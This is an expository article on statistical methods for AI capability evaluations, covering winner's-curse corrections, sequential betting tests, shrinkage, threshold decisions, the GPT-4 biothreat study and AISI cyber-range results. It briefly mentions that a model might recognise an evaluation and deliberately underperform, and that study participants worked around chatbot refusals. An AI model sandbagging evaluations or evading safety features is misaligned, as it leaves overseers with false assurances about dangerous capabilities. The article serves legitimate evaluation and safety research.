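Reusing the tasks is a much more serious problem. In the earlier yes-or-no exam, a majority vote over 100 random answer sheets scored about 79%. A Bonferroni correction with K = 101 would give a lower bound of about 63%, even though the person's true rate is 50%. He submitted only 101 sheets, but the last one could have been any of 2¹⁰⁰ possible sheets, depending on the earlier scores. Correcting for all of those would give a valid bound, but one too low to be useful.

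Adaptive allocation causes a separate problem. If a configuration gets more runs because it has done well so far, a bound that assumes a fixed number of runs no longer has its stated error rate. The same problem affects the conditional and hybrid methods, which assume that each score's error follows a known normal distribution.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

Anytime-valid tests keep their error rate no matter how often the evaluator checks the results or when she stops. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) applies one to searches that replace the current configuration when a new one does better.

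PACE runs both configurations on the same tasks and ignores tasks that both pass or both fail. Every remaining task is a win or a loss for the challenger. If the challenger is no better than the incumbent, a win is at most as likely as a loss. The test treats each of these tasks as a bet, starting with a wealth E of 1:

E ← E · (1 + λ) after a win, and E ← E · (1 − λ) after a loss.

Shawn sets λ to 0.5, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The test accepts the challenger as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error rate α of 5%. In a fair game the wealth stays at 1 on average, and Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. Eight wins in a row are enough to accept a challenger (1.5⁸ is 25.6), and with one loss it takes ten wins.

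Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen language models while a second model repeatedly rewrote their prompts. The test used 40 tasks to decide whether to accept each rewrite and 120 others to check those decisions. In one experiment, the starting prompt included a harmful instruction, so there was one large improvement to find. Accepting every measured gain led to an average of three or more changes per run, 30% to 42% of which did not help. PACE accepted only the real improvement. In another experiment, where no real improvement was available, accepting every measured gain led to 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE accepted fewer than one.

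An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about as well as PACE in both experiments. PACE's advantage is that the evaluator doesn't have to choose the number of tasks in advance and can often stop early. In the first experiment, it used about 18% fewer evaluations than the simple rule.

PACE is weak at detecting small gains. When Shawn made the harmful instruction milder, so that removing it was worth 18 points, PACE secured 14 points on average and the simple rule secured all 18. Smaller gains are even harder to detect. Suppose the challenger's true rate is 45%, the incumbent's is 40%, and they disagree on 20% of tasks. The challenger then wins 62.5% of the disagreements. With half of the wealth at stake on each disagreement, it has to win about 63% just to keep its wealth from shrinking in the long run, so the test will probably never accept it. With 40 tasks there would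 be about eight disagreements, and the challenger would have to win all of them. A stake of a quarter suits this case best, but the wealth would still take about 95 disagreements, or 475 tasks, to reach 20.

*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) shows the same trade-off in an automated loop for improving robot control programs. It compared two anytime-valid tests. Both accepted worthless changes less than 1% of the time, but one detected real improvements 61% of the time and the other 86%. The loop had recorded a success rate of 53% for one version and 48% for the current best, and its acceptance test rejected the switch. When the developers reran both versions with two new random seeds and 100 attempts per seed, both scored 46%.

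### What the guarantee leaves out

PACE's 5% error rate applies to each challenger separately. If an evaluator tests 20 challengers and none is better than the incumbent, she should expect up to one false acceptance, and the chance of at least one could be as high as 64%. She can divide the error rate by 20 here too, but then the wealth has to reach 400 instead of 20, which takes 15 wins in a row instead of eight.

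That division may reduce statistical power only slightly in large evaluations. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) applies betting tests to public rankings of models, where the number of pairwise comparisons grows with the square of the number of models. In its simulations, the sharpest available correction confirmed about 7% more true differences than Bonferroni after 500 test items, and at most 3% more by 4,000.

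Even the guarantee for each challenger assumes that the evaluator chose the challenger before seeing its results on the test tasks. Hu and Tang point out that two common practices void it. One is to generate several challengers, pick the best scorer and then test it on the same tasks. A worthless challenger has a 1 in 256 chance of winning its first eight disagreements, but the chance that at least one of 20 independent worthless challengers does so is about 7.5%. That already exceeds 5%, without counting the other ways to reach a wealth of 20.

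The other practice is to use the same tasks in every round. If the search writes a challenger after seeing which of these tasks the incumbent failed, the challenger may win on them without being better in general. The bias can also favor the incumbent if it won through luck on these tasks. Shawn's loop reuses its 40 tasks, and Shawn says that the theorem covers each decision but not this dependence between rounds.

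Hu and Tang ran PACE and other rules in their own loops and judged them by performance on held-out questions. None reliably did better over a whole run than accepting every measured gain, so limiting false acceptances does not necessarily produce a better final configuration. Shawn had found a decline when every measured gain was accepted and no improvement was available. Hu and Tang saw this decline in their exploratory runs but not in the runs they had registered in advance.

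A test can also account for the bias from choosing a leader. *Mitigating the Winner's Curse While Controlling Multiplicity* (2026) does this for pass-or-fail results in clinical trials that compare several doses of a drug. It shows that, if all the doses are equally good and each gets one patient per round, the leader's count gains an unfair advantage only in rounds that begin with a tie for the lead. With r tied leaders and a true success rate θ, the highest count rises with probability 1 − (1 − θ)ʳ instead of θ.

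In the search with 20 configurations that each pass 30% of the time, all 20 are tied at the start, so the first round adds 0.7 passes of luck to the leader's count. Later rounds add less, and after ten rounds luck has added 2.8 passes in total, so the winner averages 5.8 passes instead of the 3 expected from its pass rate. The test subtracts an upper limit on this advantage and remains valid whenever the experimenter stops. It assumes that every configuration gets the same number of runs, so it doesn't directly cover a search that shifts runs towards the leaders.

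### What current tools offer

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that evaluators can use for the standard corrections instead of programming their own. It takes a table with one row per model and question and calculates confidence intervals, including the exact kind used for the bounds above. It can also compare two models on shared questions, account for clusters of related questions, estimate how many questions a comparison needs, and apply Holm's correction to the comparisons between all pairs of models in the table.

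Chandrahas checked a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After a correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not statistically significant. Only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions, which makes differences harder to detect. Mandujano Reyes had the individual answers of six models to 1,497 shared questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after either a Bonferroni or a Holm correction.

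These corrections adjust for the number of models in the table. If a developer tried 20 configurations of its model and entered only the best, the library corrects for one model. An evaluator could enter all 20 as separate rows, but the Holm correction would then show which configurations differ from one another. It would not give a corrected bound on the winner's success rate.

None of evalci's six functions calculates a conditional, hybrid or zoom interval, runs an anytime-valid test, or adjusts for an adaptive search. Zrnic and Fithian have published code for the zoom correction, and the Bonferroni bound needs only a standard exact interval at a stricter error rate. None of these tools gives a useful bound from the search scores alone if the search used the same tasks to rewrite its candidates.

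## Shrinking the winning score towards the average

A corrected lower bound is deliberately cautious. If the best of 20 configurations passes 6 of 10 runs, the bound is about 17%, which few people would call the most likely true rate. Shrinkage gives a single best guess by moving the winning score towards the group's average.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose the 20 configurations average 30%. The evaluator knows the winner's score, which is 60% with a standard error of about 14.5 points. She also has a prior, which is what she would have guessed about the winner before testing it. If the true rates of such configurations follow a bell curve around 30% with a standard deviation of 5 points, her prior is 30%, give or take 5 points.

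When both the prior and the noise are bell-shaped, the best estimate is a weighted average of the two, with each weight proportional to one over the variance. The prior's variance is 5², or 25, and the score's is 14.5², or about 210. The group average therefore gets about 89% of the weight and the winner's score 11%. Rearranged, the weighted average is

corrected score = group average + h² × (winner's score − group average),

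where h² is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences. Here h² is 25/(25 + 210), or 0.11, so the corrected score is 30 + 0.11 × 30, or about 33%. The true rate could still differ from this, with a standard deviation of about 4.7 points.

The result depends heavily on how much the evaluator thinks the true rates vary.

| Standard deviation of true rates | h² | Corrected score for a winner at 60% |
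|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 30% |
| 5 points | 0.11 | 33% |
| 10 points | 0.32 | 40% |
| 20 points | 0.66 | 50% |

Shrinkage doesn't change the order of configurations if they all have the same number of runs, but it can reorder them after an adaptive search, which gives some configurations more runs than others. With a standard deviation of 10 points, a configuration that passed 6 of 10 runs has a corrected score of 40%, while one that passed 50 of 100 has 47%, because its score is less noisy and so shrinks less. The second is the better choice despite its lower search score.

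### Why there is no second correction for selection

The rule doesn't include the number of configurations tried, so a winner at 60% has the same corrected score whether it came from 20 configurations or 2,000, provided the average and spread are the same. Smith and Winkler proposed this kind of Bayesian estimate as the remedy in *The optimizer's curse*. The estimate needs no further adjustment for having picked the highest score.

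Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, examines the statistician Philip Dawid's 1994 argument that a Bayesian estimate needs no further correction for selection. The estimate already takes all the data into account, including the fact that a configuration scored highest. Senn illustrates the argument with simulated drugs, tested ten at a time, whose measurement noise had twice the standard deviation of their true effects. In theory, a drug that measures one unit above average should then really be 0.2 units better than average. Senn picked a drug at random in each of 500 simulated experiments, and the drug with the highest measurement in each of another 500. The estimated figures were 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the highest-measuring drugs.

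The winners had higher measurements and higher true effects than the randomly picked drugs, but among drugs with the same measurement, the winners' true effects were no lower than the others'. A configuration that scores 60% has been equally lucky, on average, whether or not another configuration scored 70%. Picking the winner makes a very high score more likely, but the rule already shrinks such scores by more points.

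This holds only if the true rates really are draws from the prior. A Bonferroni bound needs no such assumption.

### How much depends on the prior

Senn accepts the logic but finds its dependence on the prior disturbing. A bell curve with a known mean and standard deviation can be vague about any one drug, but using it as the prior amounts to knowing the whole population exactly, as if from the results of endless earlier drugs. The other nine drugs in the experiment can't add to that knowledge, so they don't affect the estimate for the winner. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, adds that checking such a curve would take dozens of known true effects, and perhaps thousands.

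Senn's alternative is a two-level prior, in which drugs tested together belong to a family with its own unknown average. In one example, the winner measures 3, the others average 1, and the prior average for all drugs is 0. The simple prior corrects the winner's value to 2. If all the drugs in a family have the same true effect, Senn's formula gives 1.6 with two drugs, about 1.3 with five and about 1.0 with 100. If most of the variation is within families, the corrected value can be slightly above 2, because the winner's value moves towards a family average of 1 instead of the overall average of 0.

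An evaluator also has to choose which configurations belong in the group. Twenty rewordings of one prompt form a natural group. But if one of them also has a new debugging tool, the average of the other 19 may be of little use for estimating its score.

### Letting the scores supply the prior

With enough configurations, the evaluator can avoid choosing a prior. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), by the Stanford statistician Bradley Efron, applies a formula from the 1950s to this problem. In the notation used here, it is

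corrected score = x + e² × (slope of ln f at x),

where x is the observed score, e is its standard error and f(x) is the density of scores, or how common each score is across all the configurations. If scores become rarer as they rise, the slope is negative and the correction is downward. A steep fall means that many more configurations score a little below x than above it, so a configuration at x has probably moved up from below by luck.

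For a bell curve of scores, the formula gives the same answer as the shrinkage rule. With an average of 30 and a variance of 235 (25 + 210), the slope at 60 is −30/235, or −0.128. Multiplying by 210 gives about −27 points, which brings 60% down to 33%. The formula becomes more useful when the scores don't follow a bell curve. If configurations cluster around 60% and the density peaks there, the slope is zero and the formula leaves a score of 60% unchanged.

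The evaluator needs only the density of the scores, not the prior. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, a paper on genetic studies, describes estimating that density by dividing the range of scores into equal intervals, as a first step towards a smooth curve. Genetic studies have enormous numbers of scores. Efron says that methods of this type need large numbers of parallel problems to be effective, and 20 configurations is not a large number. There may be only one score near 60%, which is too few to estimate the slope of the curve there.

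The formula also assumes bell-shaped noise, which only roughly approximates the noise in 10 pass-or-fail runs. In *An Empirical Bayes Method for Chi-Squared Data*, Du and Hu (2019) derived a version for chi-squared data and found that it behaved quite differently.

### Estimating h² from the logs

In a small search, the practical option is to keep the bell curve and estimate h² from the search's own records. The evaluator needs item-level logs, which show whether each configuration passed each task. Hu and Tang use roughly the following procedure.

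1. For each pair of configurations, she takes the difference between their results on every task, which is −1, 0 or 1, and calculates the variance of those differences. Half of that, averaged over all pairs, is the noise variance per task.
2. She divides it by the number of tasks to get the noise variance of a score.
3. She calculates the variance of the configurations' scores and subtracts the noise variance. The remainder is the estimated variance of the true rates, or zero if the result is negative.
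4. She divides the remainder by the variance of the scores to get h².

Comparing configurations with each other cancels their shared error. Suppose the 20 configurations all ran on the same 10 tasks, and any two typically get different results on 30% of them. The noise variance per task is then about 0.15, so each score has a standard error of 12.2 points. If the 20 scores have a standard deviation of 13.5 points, the true rates have an estimated standard deviation of 5.7 points, h² is 0.18 and the winner's corrected score is 35%.

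That estimate is imprecise because it is a small difference between two larger numbers. The variance of 20 scores typically has a standard error of about a third of its value, and here that error is nearly twice the estimated variance of the true rates. If the scores' variance were one standard error lower, h² would be zero and the corrected score would be 30%; if it were one standard error higher, h² would be 0.38 and the corrected score would be 41%.

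Hu and Tang tested the procedure on their instruction-rewriting searches, using only results available up to each round. With 16 questions, the best rewrites' measured advantages over their groups were 5.0 points too large on average. After shrinkage, the average was within 0.6 points of the advantage on 600 held-out questions. But the estimate of h² from a single search had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21, which is large given that the real share of the winner's advantage ranged from 1% to 51% across settings. For a winner 30 points above its group, an error of 0.15 in h² changes the corrected score by 4.5 points.

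They also tried shrinkage on the total gains in their audit experiment. Across the 151 searches with 16 questions, it reduced the average overstatement from 10.8 points to 0.7, but the typical error was still 10.7 points, the same as for a 16-question audit. With 256 questions, shrinkage raised the typical error slightly, from 4.7 points to 5.3.

The small average error also hid large errors in opposite directions. Under the rule that accepted every measured gain, the average error within a setting ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. On TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, the first rewrites were large real improvements, and shrinkage removed too much. On the banking and mathematics tasks, it removed too little. Errors from reusing the same questions had raised the scores of all the rewrites together, and comparing rewrites within a group can't reveal this shared error.

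A prior can also come from earlier searches. Hu and Tang used one from separate pilot runs to predict how much the first accepted rewrite's gain would be overstated. With 16 questions, they predicted 9.0 points, and the actual average was 9.1. Predictions for single settings, based on four to six rewrites each, were much less accurate. In one setting the prediction was 5.9 points and the actual figure 1.9, and in another they were 7.0 and 12.9. When Hu and Tang used such priors to decide which rewrites to accept, a prior from another model on the same task still helped, but one from another task did no better than an ordinary significance test. A prior taken from last year's models is therefore likely to be too low for a model that can do something new.

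### One real success among many failures

In a safety evaluation, shrinkage fails most seriously when one configuration has a real advantage over the others. Suppose 19 configurations have a true success rate of 30%, and the twentieth has a tool that raises its rate to 60%. It passes 6 of its 10 runs, matching its true rate.

The true rates of the 20 configurations average 31.5%, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. Even if the evaluator knew both figures, a bell-shaped prior would give an h² of 0.17 and a corrected score of 36%. Under that prior, a true rate of 60% is more than four standard deviations above the average, so nearly all of the lead counts as luck under the rule.

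A heavy-tailed prior allows for rare, extreme values. A simple version gives each configuration a 95% chance of being ordinary, with a true rate of 30%, and a 5% chance of being exceptional, with a true rate anywhere between 0% and 100%. The table compares the two priors for a configuration that keeps passing 60% of its runs, and shows the probability each assigns to a true rate above 50%, a level that might worry the evaluator.

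| Runs | Bell-shaped: corrected score | Bell-shaped: chance of exceeding 50% | Heavy-tailed: corrected score | Heavy-tailed: chance of exceeding 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 1% | 33% | 8% |
| 30 | 42% | 7% | 53% | 67% |
| 100 | 51% | 56% | 60% | 98% |

After 10 runs, the heavy-tailed prior gives a slightly lower corrected score than the bell curve. This is appropriate, because on average about 0.9 of the 19 ordinary configurations would score 60% or more by luck, so no prior could identify the real success from 10 runs. Under the bell curve, the chance that the configuration's true success rate exceeds 50% is 1%, and an evaluator might reasonably stop testing. Under the heavy-tailed prior it is 8%, which is a reason to test further.

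Twenty more runs would cost a tenth of what she has already spent. If the configuration passes 12 of them, the heavy-tailed estimate rises to 53%, while under the bell-shaped one the chance that the rate is above 50% is still only 7%. The share of configurations she assumed to be exceptional still matters after these 20 runs. If she had set it at 1% instead of 5%, the chance that this configuration is exceptional would be 41% instead of 79%. After 100 runs, that choice makes almost no difference.

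*Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) lists a family of estimators based on sparse priors, which assume that most effects are zero and a few are not. These estimators treat scores on either side of a threshold differently, so they can shrink ordinary scores heavily and leave extreme ones mostly unchanged. Among methods that don't use a prior, none works best everywhere. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the uncorrected winning score had the least bias when the options differed greatly, while cross-fitting, which chooses the winner on one part of the data and scores it on another, did best when they were similar. An evaluator who doesn't know how much the options differ can't tell from the winning score alone how much to correct it.

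The extra runs avoid this difficulty because they don't depend on a prior. If she decides on 20 in advance and the configuration passes 12, its score on those runs alone is 60%, with a Wilson interval from 39% to 78%, which excludes the ordinary configurations' 30%. An ordinary configuration with a lucky start would have passed about 6.

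## Avoiding false alarms and missed capabilities at a threshold

Twenty extra runs can show that a 60% score was more than luck, but the evaluator still has to turn her results into a decision. Suppose the developer's policy requires extra safeguards for any model with a true success rate of at least 50% at breaking into the practice networks. She can raise a false alarm by declaring that a model has crossed this threshold when it hasn't, or miss a capability by declaring that it hasn't when it has.

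When 20 configurations each have a true pass rate of 30% and get 10 runs, the raw search score gives a false alarm in about 96% of searches, because at least one configuration passes 5 or more runs. With only five configurations, the figure would be about 56%. The verdict on the same model would therefore depend on the number of configurations tried, even though all of them are equally good.

### Three rules for fifty fresh runs

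Fifty fresh runs of the frozen winner remove the luck of the search, but the new score is still noisy. She could use three rules to compare it with the threshold. The bounds are exact, at a 5% error rate. The table shows how often each rule gives the wrong answer if the winner's true rate is 30%, well below the threshold, or 55%, just above it.

| Rule | Passes needed to declare the threshold crossed | False alarm at a true 30% | Miss at a true 55% |
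|---|---|---|---|
| The score is at least 50% | 25 | 0.2% | 20% |
| The lower bound is above 50% | 32 | under 0.001% | 87% |
| The upper bound is not below 50% | 19 | 14% | 0.5% |

The cut-offs for the second and third rules come from a configuration whose true pass rate is exactly at the 50% threshold. It passes 32 or more of 50 runs about 3% of the time, and 31 or more about 6% of the time. Because 6% exceeds the 5% error rate, the lower bound is above 50% only with 32 or more passes. By symmetry, the upper bound is below 50% only with 18 or fewer.

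The first rule is a fair compromise only if the true rate is well away from 50%. At exactly 50%, its result is close to a coin toss. The second rule almost never raises a false alarm about a weak model, but it misses a strong one fairly often. A configuration with a true rate of 70% falls short of 32 passes about 14% of the time. The third rule often raises false alarms, and would flag a configuration with a true rate of 45% about 87% of the time.

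### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

An evaluator can show that the model has crossed the 50% threshold only if the lowest plausible true rate is above 50%, and that it hasn't only if the highest plausible rate is below 50%. Failing to show that the model has crossed therefore doesn't show that it hasn't. A score of 27 out of 50, for example, has a lower bound of about 42% and an upper bound of about 66%, so the evaluator can't conclude either way.

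She could therefore report the threshold as crossed at 32 passes or more, not crossed at 18 or fewer, and undecided in between. A configuration with a true rate of 55% ends up undecided about 87% of the time, and one at 30% about 14% of the time. To resolve an undecided result, she needs more runs, either planned in advance or analysed with a test that allows for continuous checking. The closer the true rate is to the threshold, the more runs she needs. If the true rate is 55%, she needs about 620 fresh runs for an 80% chance that the lower bound is above 50%.

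A claim that some configuration has crossed the threshold needs a correction for the number tried, such as Bonferroni's, because any of the 20 could have scored high by luck. She doesn't need this correction to claim that none has crossed. If one really is above 50%, she can wrongly rule out a crossing only if that configuration's own upper bound falls below its true value, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many others she tested.

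But all 20 upper bounds have to be below 50%, which takes many runs. With 10 runs each, a configuration could pass at most once and still qualify, and all 20 would practically never do so if their true rates were 30%. With 100 runs each, or 2,000 in total, each could pass up to 41 times, and at the same true rates all 20 would qualify about 87% of the time. Testing only the winner takes far fewer runs, but it can show only that the winner's rate is below 50%.

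### Letting the costs choose the rule

A 5% error rate is a convention, but the cut-off should depend on how bad each mistake would be. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that missing a dangerous capability can lead to a decision that puts people at risk. They add that an evaluation that is too strict holds back useful models, and that people may have stopped trusting it by the time a real danger appears.

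Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard way to combine these costs with the evidence. Let L be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, and let O₀ be the odds, before testing, that the model has crossed the threshold. The test results multiply those odds by a likelihood ratio Λ, which is how probable the results would be if the model had crossed, divided by how probable they would be if it hadn't. The evaluator should treat the model as having crossed when

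O₀ × Λ × L > 1.

For simplicity, suppose the true rate is either 30% or 55%, and the two are equally likely beforehand. For k passes in 50 runs, Λ is (0.55/0.30)ᵏ × (0.45/0.70)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ. With 19 passes, Λ is about 0.11, so the lower rate is about nine times as likely as the higher one. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, she should still act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Passes needed to treat the threshold as crossed | False alarm at a true 30% | Miss at a true 55% |
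|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 19 | 14% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 17 | 32% | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 55% | 0.01% |

The third rule from the earlier comparison, with its cut-off of 19, is the right choice here when a miss is roughly 9 to 25 times as bad as a false alarm. The first rule, with a cut-off of 25, would be right only if a *false alarm* were at least 20 times as bad as a miss, and the lower-bound rule only if it were more than 30,000 times as bad. Few people would defend those ratios for a dangerous capability. The exact numbers would change if the true rate could take other values, or if the evaluator had good reason to think beforehand that the model was weak, since a tenfold lower prior for a strong model would offset a miss being ten times as bad.

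According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may likewise deliberately send too many models for detailed assessment, since missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than doing extra tests. It also advises leaving a margin for techniques that people discover after release, or treating a result as valid only for a limited time. A margin requires more runs. If the evaluator expects better prompts to add 10 points, she has to show that the true rate is below 40% instead of 50%. A configuration with a true rate of 30% would then pass only about a third of the time with 50 runs, but about 90% of the time with 200 runs.

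People are tempted to adjust these choices once they know the score. Gekker and colleagues therefore want evaluators to define and agree on the threshold while designing the evaluation, so that experts can agree from the results whether the model has crossed it.

### The dispute over GPT-4 and biological threats

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) shows what can happen without an agreed threshold. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people with at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 had a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Each participant worked on five tasks covering the stages of making a biological threat, and specialists who didn't know who had used the model graded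 the answers.

On a ten-point scale of accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI tested the difference for each task, each of five measures and each group, applied a Bonferroni correction, and found nothing statistically significant. It concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". In a footnote, OpenAI added that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without the correction.

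Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that this was the wrong correction. Bonferroni's method protects against searching many unrelated comparisons for a lucky result, but this study had one obvious question, whether access to the model makes people more accurate. He also argued that groups of 25 were too small to show that there was no effect.

His second point is stronger. With 25 people in each group, an uncorrected test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. If the correction covered all 50 comparisons (five tasks, five measures and two groups), the detectable difference rises to about 1.1 standard deviations, and the study would usually have missed a real effect smaller than that. The correction reduced false alarms in a study meant to warn of danger, although OpenAI itself wrote that misses may be much worse than false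 alarms in such evaluations.

An upper bound on the uplift would have addressed the safety question more directly. If the experts' gain of 0.88 points only just passed an uncorrected test, the upper bound at the same error rate would be about 1.8 points, twice the measured gain. OpenAI could have called that mild only if it had decided beforehand how large a gain was dangerous, and it said that nobody yet knew. It used a score of 8 out of 10 as a provisional level of concern.

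Some of Marcus's evidence for a real effect is weaker than he suggests. He notes that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen by chance one time in 32 if the tasks were independent coin flips. But the same people did all five tasks, so an unusually able group would do better on most of them. He also notes that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the level of concern on one task, compared with one of 25 without it. If the model made no difference, a split at least that lopsided in GPT-4's favor would occur about 17% of the time. The study did not establish or rule out a dangerous uplift.

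Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, made a similar criticism of this study and of one by the research organisation RAND, in which small teams planned biological attacks with or without a chatbot. Neither study found a significant difference, and Walsh thought both reports may have overstated their findings. The same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants. RAND had also added a team experienced with language models partway through, because others were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features. That team scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams, so the result depended on users' skill with the model as well as on the model itself.

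The OpenAI study may have missed some of GPT-4's ability for similar reasons. Participants worked alone, in sessions of up to five hours, and their version of the model couldn't browse or run code. The students used the ordinary version and spent part of their time working around its refusals.

Newer models soon made the result outdated. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk level for biological weapons in OpenAI's own framework, and that the company was increasing its safety testing in advance. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* later argued that flawed safety assessments could create a false sense of security, and documented dialogues in which three models released in 2024 gave accurate technical instructions. Such dialogues don't measure how much a model adds to what people can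 find online, so they can't settle the dispute over GPT-4.

### Configurations that nobody tried

The error rates so far apply only to configurations that the evaluator built, but her search may have missed the configuration that matters. Suppose only 1% of the configurations she could have built would break into most of the networks. If she tries 20 at random, she misses all the working ones with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Retesting the winner can't reveal this, because more runs only give a more precise estimate of its 30% success rate. The cautious rule's 0.5% miss rate applies to the chosen configuration, while the evaluation as a whole misses the capability at least 82% of the time.

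She would need 299 random tries for a 95% chance of including a working configuration. Even then, she might not recognise it, because a configuration with a true rate of 60% passes fewer than 6 of its first 10 runs about 37% of the time. After 20 failures, the data are still consistent with as many as 14% of configurations working.

If partial successes point towards better prompts, a skilled evaluator's adaptive search can find in 20 tries what random search would find in hundreds. It helps much less when success depends on a setting nobody thought to vary, such as the token budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an example from a set of narrow hacking tasks, on which AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Under this limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks. It solved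 the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

Kaur works out how much a search that finds nothing is worth. For ordinary tests with a fixed list of prompts, the calculation is the same as for the 20 random configurations. A model that gives harmful answers at a rate p gives none to n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful requests, would let a model with a harm rate of 1% through with a clean record only 0.5% of the time. At a harm rate of 0.1%, it would do so 59% of the time, and at 0.01%, 95% of the time. A clean record on AdvBench therefore supports the claim that the harm rate is below about 0.57%, or one in 174. (The quick version of this bound is 3/n, known as the rule of three.)

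Testing for rare harms takes an impractical number of prompts. Kaur calculates how many are needed to tell a harmful rate from one half as large, when a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and the two rates are equally likely beforehand. The answer is 915 prompts for a harmful rate of 1%, but about 92,000 for 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's audit has 2,100 prompts. The calculations also assume independent prompts, but many suites contain variations on a few templates, which makes a run with no harmful responses weaker evidence of safety.

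Adaptive searches require a different way of counting trials. Kaur argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each guided by the last, has carried out one trial, because the attempts aren't independent. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared information. By this standard, the evaluator's 20 adaptively chosen configurations are a single trial, and 299 successive revisions of one prompt wouldn't count as the 299 tries in the earlier calculation.

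The value of that trial depends on how well the search distinguishes capable models from incapable ones. To measure this, the evaluator can run the same search on a model known to have the capability (a positive control) and on one known to lack it. Suppose the search reports the capability 90% of the time for the first model and 10% of the time for the second. The search is then nine times as likely to find nothing with an incapable model as with a capable one. If the model being tested had a 50% chance of being capable beforehand, finding nothing lowers that chance to 10%.

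If the search reported the capability for 90% of capable models but also for 85% of incapable ones, five independent failures to find it would lower the odds that the model is capable by less than a single failure of the better search. A high detection rate is therefore of little use by itself. Kaur's rates are illustrative, and the second is hard to estimate. The positive control can also mislead if the model under test recognises the evaluation and deliberately underperforms while the control doesn't.

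### When an attacker can try again

A threshold on the success rate of a single run can be too high if an attacker can try repeatedly. At a true rate of 30%, the chance of at least one success is 83% in five independent attempts and about 97% in ten. If the developer is concerned about an attacker having an even chance of success within ten attempts, the corresponding single-run threshold is about 6.7%, far below 50%.

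The ten-attempt figure assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a computer knows at once whether it worked. Someone who asks a model for ten laboratory procedures and can't tell which three are correct still has only a 30% chance of choosing a good one, unless testing them is quick and cheap. If each failed attempt also carries a 20% chance that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out, the chance of success within ten attempts falls from 97% to about 68%.

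With repeated attempts, the effect of the winner's curse also depends on the true success rate. If the true rate is 30%, an inflated score of 58% raises the estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts from 97% to nearly 100%, which is unlikely to alter a decision. If the true rate is 1%, the real chance is about 10%. When 20 such configurations get 10 runs each, at least one will probably pass a run. That success is real, but the resulting score of 10% is mostly luck, and it would imply a 65% chance of success in ten attempts.

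### Results from AISI's simulated networks

AISI's tests on simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, show how these measures can lead to different conclusions. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version later succeeded in 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI didn't publish intervals with these success counts, but the intervals are easy to calculate.

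| Model and range | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

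If the threshold were a 50% success rate, none of the first four results could show that a model was above or below it. The rise from 3 to 6 successes is also weak evidence of improvement on this range, since the newer of two equally good versions would lead by at least that much about 18% of the time. But if the threshold concerned what an attacker could do with ten attempts, even the lower end of the first interval gives a 68% chance of at least one success. If it concerned whether the model can complete the attack at all, the first success showed that it can.

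These ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so failed attempts had no consequences for the model. AISI therefore said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems.

The first version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete the second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first. The newer version soon completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI pointed out that a later version of the same model can considerably change an estimate of its capability, with no new product release.

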